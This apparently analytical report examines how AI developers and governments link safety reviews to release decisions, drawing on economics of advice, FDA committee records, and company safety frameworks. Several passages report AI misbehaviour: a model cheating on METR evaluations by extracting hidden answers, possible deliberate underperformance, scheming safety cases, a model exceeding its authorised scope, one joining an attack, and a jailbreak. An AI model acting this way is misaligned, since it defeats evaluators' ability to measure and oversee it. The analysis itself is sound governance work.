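The example assumes that reviewers report what they find. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models an adviser whose goals differ from the decision-maker's. Only the adviser knows the facts, the decision-maker can't check what the adviser says, and there is no direct penalty for misreporting. A reviewer who wants slightly tighter restrictions than the executive has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The executive expects this and discounts the warning, so the reviewer can convey only broad categories of danger.

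In a standard example, danger is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and the executive wants restrictions that match it exactly. If the reviewer always wants them 0.05 tighter, the executive can believe at most three different reports, and the most alarming of these covers everything from about 0.47 to 1. If the gap in preferences reaches 0.25, no report carries any information. Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by showing evidence the executive can check, such as a working exploit or a full transcript, because the executive then doesn't have to trust the reviewer's motives.

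In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. A chief executive who has no time to read the test results will usually approve whatever the safety team recommends, so the team has real authority without formal authority. Reviewers with a veto can have formal authority but little real authority if they depend on the developer for everything they know. Authority also affects effort, because reviewers who expect executives to overrule them have less reason to spend weeks looking for a subtle problem.

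In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein concluded that a decision-maker does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice if the difference in aims is small compared with what the decision-maker doesn't know. In the example with a gap of 0.05, an executive who lets the reviewer decide gets restrictions that are always slightly too tight, but one who keeps the decision makes larger errors because the reviewer's advice is vague. The average squared error is 0.0025 with delegation and about 0.016 with advice, more than six times as large.

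All three papers judge the outcome by the aims of the person who starts with the authority. For an AI release, that person may be the one whose interests differ most from the public's. An executive might reject a rule that would serve the public well, so these models can't show that companies will defer to reviewers as much as they should without outside pressure.

### Expertise, pressure and accountability

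The case for strong deference is that reviewers can understand test results that most executives and ministers can't, and a good review contains more information than a decision-maker's general impression. The company is also under pressure to release because of its revenue and launch date, while others bear much of the harm. A rule that makes it hard to depart from reviewers' findings works against both the decision-maker's lack of expertise and the pressure to release.

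People who favour deferring less to reviewers can point to accountability. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, voters can remove a minister, and a court may hold a company liable. An outside reviewer who wrongly blocks a useful model faces few such consequences. If reviewers in effect make the decision and it goes badly, the executive can blame them, and they can say they only gave advice.

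Safety reviewers also look for harms, and usually nobody asks them to estimate benefits. A model that finds software flaws may help thousands of organisations repair their systems, but a review of its ability to attack systems would leave that out. Someone has to weigh the benefits against the harms, although if the developer does this, it may be tempted to count its own sales as a public benefit.

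How much weight a finding should carry also depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a review catches only half of the dangerous models and flags 30% of the safe ones. With the same 5% starting point, a flag raises the chance that the model is dangerous to only about 8%, below the 9% cutoff. The decision-maker would be right to release the model with or without the flag, and giving these reviewers a veto would mostly block safe models.

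Reviewers' expertise is a reason to defer to them on how likely the harm is. But the decision-maker should be free to judge whether the risk is worth taking, because the decision-maker is accountable for the release and reviewers may neglect its benefits. This matches the Red Book's division between assessing a risk and managing it, although reviewers also have to make value judgements.

### Value judgements inside the review

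The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

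Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to choices researchers make before they reach a conclusion, such as how to classify evidence. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while leaving it out makes them more likely to permit a harmful one.

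AI reviewers do the same when they choose how readily to flag a model. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example become more cautious, catching 95% of dangerous models but flagging 30% of safe ones. This raises the total loss from 195 to 310 if the harm is ten times the benefit, but lowers it from 595 to 410 if the harm is 50 times the benefit. The reviewers therefore need some view of how bad the harm would be to choose between the two settings.

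The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and leaving others to act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 30% has still accepted that the evidence is good enough to support that figure. Even so, Jeffrey's advice would help with AI models, because a report that gives results under several assumptions leaves more of the choice to the decision-maker than a bare "pass". The organisation can also decide who sets the flag, and tell the reviewers before they start.

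### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Drug regulation has a long record of decisions made after expert advice. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote, usually in public. The vote doesn't bind the agency, so it counts as recorded advice on the scale of five rules.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of them, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. According to Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, the FDA was more restrictive in 62 of these disagreements. Of those, 48 concerned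 new products, 29 of which the FDA later approved. The FDA was less restrictive in 21 cases, 12 of which were decisions not to take a safety measure, such as adding a warning, within a year.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered 409 meetings of drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that they could compare with a later action, the FDA's action matched 88%. For new drugs, they measured agreement at two points:

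| Committee vote | FDA in agreement one year later | FDA in agreement by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced.

The two studies' apparent disagreement about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers comes mostly from how long the researchers waited before counting approvals. After one year, Daval and colleagues' figures include 22 new drugs that the FDA had not approved despite a positive vote and eight that it had approved despite a negative one. The agency was thus stricter in 73% of disagreements about new drugs, close to Zhang's overall figure. By November 2022, five drugs with positive votes remained unapproved, and 20 with negative votes had been approved. Companies had often had years to produce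 new evidence, so many of those 20 approvals need not mean that the FDA rejected its advisers' reasoning. But the agency rarely asked a committee to review a drug again. In the six cases where a committee voted again after a negative vote, the second vote was positive.

High agreement doesn't prove that the committees influenced the FDA. Both favoured most of the drugs, so the votes and the FDA's decisions after one year would have matched about 55% of the time even if they had been unrelated. The actual figure was 86%, so there is a strong connection, but Daval and colleagues point out several possible causes. The advisers may persuade the agency, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on a committee that the agency has organised to favour the result it wants. The FDA chooses which drugs go to a committee and how to word the question. It also adds temporary members for particular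 meetings, and *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that they made up half of the voting members at 88 meetings. The FDA's actions matched the temporary members' majority slightly more often than the permanent members', but the difference could easily be chance.

A case from 2026 shows why agreement between a committee's vote and the FDA's decision is weak evidence that the vote influenced the decision. In July, a committee voted 9–3 against deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and in November the FDA rejected it. But BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* reported that FDA staff had argued before the meeting that the main trial had missed its goals. According to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’*, the agency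 also gave its own reason for the rejection, citing data integrity problems that its inspectors had found and the company disputed.

The day after the deramiocel vote, the same committee voted 10–3 for RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, although FDA reviewers had called its trial "not interpretable". So committees don't simply repeat what the staff tell them. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reported that the FDA's deadline then passed without a decision. RP1 is a better test of a committee's influence than deramiocel because the vote differed from the staff's earlier view. An AI developer could create the same kind of evidence by having its executives write down a provisional decision before they read a review.

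A high agreement rate can also hide a decline in how often an agency asks for advice. The number of FDA drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while agreement stayed fairly steady. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted only seven votes in 2025, and that the FDA went against three of them. Jefferies put the disagreement rate for 2020 to 2024 at 16%. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, but the fall in meetings matters more, because the agreement rate leaves out decisions the agency made without asking for advice.

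### Aducanumab

The best-known departure concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. When it analysed a fuller set of data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined more slowly, but the other trial showed no such benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether the successful trial, taken alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain.

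The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, a route for serious diseases that accepts an indirect measure if it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA relied on the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain, but it had not asked the committee to vote on whether this was a sufficient basis for approval. The agency could defend its decision as the answer to a new question, but its advisers could object that it had changed the question after they gave an answer it did not want.

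Three committee members resigned. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, and readers may want to bear that in mind when weighing its criticism of the FDA. The agency narrowed the drug's label within weeks. It also published a written answer to the committee's concerns, which the FDA does not usually do, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. In 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Sales were tiny, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

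The advisory committee on aducanumab could not stop the approval, but its public vote gave doctors and insurers a reason to be sceptical. The vote had an effect partly because one large public insurer could refuse to pay for the drug. An AI developer sells to many customers, none of whom has comparable influence over the market. Aducanumab's failure also doesn't prove that the FDA was wrong about amyloid. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid plaques, slowed decline modestly in a large trial and received full approval in 2023, after a committee voted 6–0 that the trial had confirmed its benefit. The aducanumab advisers had a good case that the evidence they saw was weak, but this doesn't mean the drug could never work.

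### How reliable AI reviews are so far

How much to defer to reviewers depends on how often they miss dangerous models and how often they flag safe ones. Nobody knows either rate for AI, and two reviews from 2026 show why the rates are hard to measure.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

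Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They praised the company for setting out its reasoning openly, but found that the tests gave moderate support for narrow claims about how the model performed on those tasks and weak support for the claims that mattered, about what the model could do in real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

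The reviewers also challenged the first part of the argument, citing two incidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example seriously challenges the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, though it was an accident and so does not show how easily a saboteur could escape detection. The Knight Capital example is weaker. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers wrote their own definition, which set the threshold for financial losses at $1 billion, more than twice what Knight Capital lost.

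Their definition is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, and other reviewers could have defined the term differently. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. This is a good way to find gaps, but a decision-maker should read the result as a list of objections rather than a balanced estimate of danger. The reviewers found that the argument for Gemini's safety was incomplete, not that Gemini was dangerous. Whether that should stop a release depends on who has the burden of proof.

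Two members of the team tried to weigh the evidence by asking how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. The worked example makes the same comparison with its 80% and 10%. The team found the exercise useful but gave no numbers in the main text, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The team also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to release the model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that there is little consensus on how developers should act on external assessments.

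METR ran into a different problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the Hugging Face attack. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

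| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. Counting cheating as failure could understate what the model can do, since stealing an answer takes some skill, while counting it as success could credit the model with software work it never did. METR published all three results, which let readers see how much the figure depended on how cheating was counted.

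METR still reached an overall judgement. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR also took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. The next month, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so noticing such behaviour had not been enough to prevent harm.

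OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR said both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and that it had not changed its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A decision-maker at OpenAI could reasonably give a lot of weight to the finding that the model cheated, because METR saw it happen. The conclusion about the Critical threshold deserved less weight because it relied partly on OpenAI's own scores.

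## How AI companies connect review to release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for handling dangerous abilities in their models. All three leave the release decision with the company, but they differ in who can advise on it, approve it or overrule it. To compare them, suppose that tests at each company suggest a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon.

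### OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, classifies this ability as High, one level below Critical. The testers send their results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold, but the group also weighs other evidence, such as flaws in the tests. It can conclude that the model has reached the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or work by outside experts.

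If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the planned protections work and how much risk would remain. The review group then makes its recommendation. OpenAI asks it to keep any requests for further action "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the reviewers have to consider the launch as well as the risk.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes clauses that let leaders accept the remaining risk and decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

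OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice, which the company's leaders can reject without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The board's power is closer to a veto, but a release goes ahead unless the directors step in, and they can do that only if they know about the problem.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deployment, with redactions where necessary. The group's recommendation is not on that list, so outsiders may never learn whether leaders followed it.

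The group's role may also be shrinking. Under the 2025 text, it receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model, but it has only an optional part in the stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026. This could be because there are now many more minor decisions to review.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) lists the same ability as its first threshold. Anthropic already has protections for models at this level, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, and promises to maintain or improve them. The company therefore mainly has to decide whether those protections are good enough for the new model.

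Staff experts assess the risk and colleagues look for weaknesses in their draft. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The officer, a staff member, carries out the policy, approves relevant releases and settles questions about what the policy means. After approving a risk report, the two send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of the company's directors.

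The responsible scaling officer shares the decision with the chief executive instead of advising on it. If a release needs both approvals, the officer has a veto. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two, and the officer works for a company that the chief executive runs. The board and the Trust usually hear about a decision after it is made. They have a veto in one case, when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Both must then approve the risk report.

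Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which includes its explanation of why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. These reports don't coincide with launches, but Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. "Highly capable" means that the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The biological weapons result would not trigger this requirement, but Anthropic sometimes invites reviewers anyway, as it did when METR reviewed the Claude Opus 4.6 report.

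Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review itself, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes to move this review earlier so that it finishes before the board and the Trust consider the report.

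Anthropic also defines, revises and applies the threshold that makes outside review compulsory. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It has since reworded the threshold twice. Under the July revision, a model does not cross it if progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic made this change to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a sensible aim, but the change also makes outside review less likely to become compulsory.

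### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is harder to follow because it does not name the people who decide. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, the company would compare the biological weapons result with a Critical Capability Level, its term for a threshold, and prepare a safety case. An "appropriate governance function" would then consider the case. Version 2.0 had named three internal councils, but Stelling and colleagues found that the company had removed the councils' names.

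The company aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of these levels and poses a material risk to public safety, but it does not commit to publishing the results. Its 2026 text provides for external evaluations only "as appropriate", according to Charnock and colleagues. The company can therefore choose whether to hear outside evaluators' advice at all, which puts them at the weakest point of the scale. Placing the internal body on the scale requires knowing who its members are and whether executives can overrule it.

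| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the result | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, then the chief executive and responsible scaling officer | An unnamed governance body |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, with internal feedback | Not stated |
| Who decides | OpenAI Leadership | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | An unnamed governance body |
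| Who can stop or reverse it | The board | The board and the Trust, if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Not stated |
| What outsiders see | Test results and reasons for major releases | Regular risk reports, and some outside reviews | No firm commitment to publish results |

### When a competitor lowers the standard

All three companies let a competitor's conduct affect how much safety they require of themselves. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and if relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided safety experts, and that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium"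 risk.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. By May 2025 the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

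Anthropic now commits to delaying a model only if the model is highly capable and one of two conditions holds. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It may pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when it would be most tempted to continue.

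In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind added a clause that lets it compare the extra risk from its model with the risk from competitors' models when it justifies a release.

These clauses have a reasonable basis, because holding back one more model prevents less harm if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. But they make each company's standard depend on the others'. OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer, yet even this condition allows it to fall to just above the level of the least careful one. Anthropic's requirement for approval by the board and the Trust is a useful check, because it applies to an argument that executives in a race have an obvious motive to use. However, the requirement applies only if someone decides that the argument plays a "major role", and under the policy the responsible scaling officer makes judgement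 calls of this sort.

The companies also know little about one another's safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had complained that it had to make costly decisions, such as pausing the training of its most capable models, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed a set level of ability. They left open how anyone would enforce the standards.

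### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish them. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and commitments worded "we may" scored lower than those worded "we will". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two colleagues then checked all the scores for consistency.

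Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The results for the three companies show how differently they arrange authority:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 20% |
| Risk governance as a whole | 35% | 49% | 12% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
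| People who can challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Board committee for risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |

OpenAI also scored 90% for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, while Anthropic scored 10% because it had no such standing committee. Yet OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, so a company can score highly for having advisers without giving them much power. Most frameworks leave the final decision to executives, but at Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or risk committee makes it. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all scored 0% on that criterion.

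The study scores documents, so a company may be more careful than its framework suggests, or may ignore what it has published. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised to share its evaluation results. The scores also depend on what the researchers chose to count. Meta scored 21%, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the third-placed company, G42 of Abu Dhabi. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, so they don't reflect the end of its unconditional pause commitment or the Trust's new powers over outside reviews.

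### GPT-4 in India

A company can bypass a review board even when it is supposed to get the board's approval, as an early case shows. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was meant to review new models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that small trials had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, although it approved them later.

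The journalist Keach Hagey wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors found out about the trials only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. No public evidence shows that the trials caused serious harm. But the safety board had no chance to withhold approval because nobody had asked for it, and OpenAI's directors could not object because they did not know about the trials. OpenAI's present board has the same weakness, because it can reverse a decision only if someone tells it in time.

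### GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rules for Critical models. The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for this level and required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

OpenAI's partial pause in August fell short of the halt described in the framework, though the company had not yet rated Astra Critical. It gave Astra that rating two days before announcing the release, in a post that described stronger safeguards for the model but still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI therefore had to work out what counted as safe enough for a Critical model while preparing to launch one.

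*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI said the team still existed. If the newspaper was right, the company reorganised its risk assessors shortly before their most difficult assessment, but outsiders cannot easily tell which account is correct.

The outside tests that OpenAI had planned before Astra's release may have influenced the safeguards or the decision to limit some functions, but OpenAI has not made clear in its announcements what the tests changed. Under the framework, OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. The evaluators could not have stopped Astra's release, so they could influence it only by persuading the company.

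### GPT-6.1 Astra

A few weeks later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The details of the tests come from the press report.

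This is good evidence that an internal review can stop a launch, but weaker evidence about the Safety Advisory Group's role, because neither account says whether the group objected, leaders acted on its advice or the board committee intervened. The reported tests were internal, and neither account credits an outside reviewer with the decision.

The two Astra decisions are also hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra's main danger came from people who might misuse its cyber abilities, and OpenAI could refuse their requests or restrict their access. Those safeguards help less against a model that goes beyond its instructions, because it can cause trouble for an honest customer too. OpenAI probably also lost less by holding back GPT-6.1, because it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. With a smaller loss from delay in the earlier worked example, the same estimate of danger would more easily justify waiting.

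### Why companies keep the decision

Companies have good reasons for wanting to make the final decision on release. Their staff have watched a model throughout its training and can examine the systems around it. Outsiders often see only what the company gives them. METR's investigators needed two extra visits to OpenAI before they had most of the records on the Hugging Face attack. An outside body that decided on releases with less information might block safe models or approve dangerous ones.

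How quickly a company can act also matters. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within days of its latest results, while an outside committee might have taken weeks to reach the same decision.

The company is also legally responsible for what it does, and giving outsiders the final say could blur that responsibility. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet such laws.

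Each of these arguments has limits. The company's knowledge is a reason for its staff to run and explain the tests, but executives can share that knowledge with a body that has less to gain from the launch. The need for speed mostly supports letting executives stop a release quickly, and a company never needs permission to hold back its own model. Legal responsibility gives executives some reason to be careful, but a fine of $1 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and a law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises also encourages it to make vague ones.

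The company's conflict of interest affects the safeguards as well as the release, because safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. The people who advise against a launch are usually employees, and at OpenAI the advisory group is made up of company leaders. They may still give honest advice, as the GPT-6.1 decision suggests, but they have more to lose from a delay than an outsider does.

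It therefore makes sense to let executives hold back any model on their own, but to require someone else's agreement before they release one over a serious written objection. Anthropic already has a version of this rule for cases that depend on competitors' conduct, and could extend it to objections from its own staff or outside reviewers. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators' serious or unresolved concerns go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Trust. These concerns could affect a release only if that body received them before the launch and the company waited for its answer.

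## How governments connect testing to release

A government earns no revenue from a launch, so it is an obvious candidate for the outside body whose agreement a company might need before a risky release. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have public bodies that can test frontier models in some circumstances, but none of the three legally requires developers to get a licence before launching one. Even so, in June 2026 US officials controlled who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

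### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review process. Section 3 describes how it should work:

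1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
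4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often say they come before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last, so the public could wait much longer than a month. It also doesn't require the agencies to report any findings or the developer to wait for them, so the developer could formally go ahead even if the agencies found something alarming on the last day. On paper, the government's reviewers have less power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation.

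The process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The access period also depends on a planned release. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so the period would not have started for that model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

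The final clause of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. As Just Security noted, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without statutory authority. But the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers and states that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. A developer therefore could not sue to hold the government to 30 days, and the government could still use other laws to restrict a model, as it did ten days later.

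### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

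The order followed a report from Amazon. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that a researcher there had found a jailbreak that might let attackers use Fable 5, and that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had turned to export controls only after begging Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

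If Anthropic's description is right, the jailbreak did not set Fable 5 apart from models already on sale, and the government had little reason to single it out. But Anthropic was judging evidence about its own product, and the government neither published the evidence it relied on nor gave details in its letter to the company. Nothing public suggests that officials issued the order because of their own reviewers' tests before launch.

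On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The last condition matters most here because it applies to models that have not been released yet. The two sides negotiated the terms in private, and the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies normally publish their rules.

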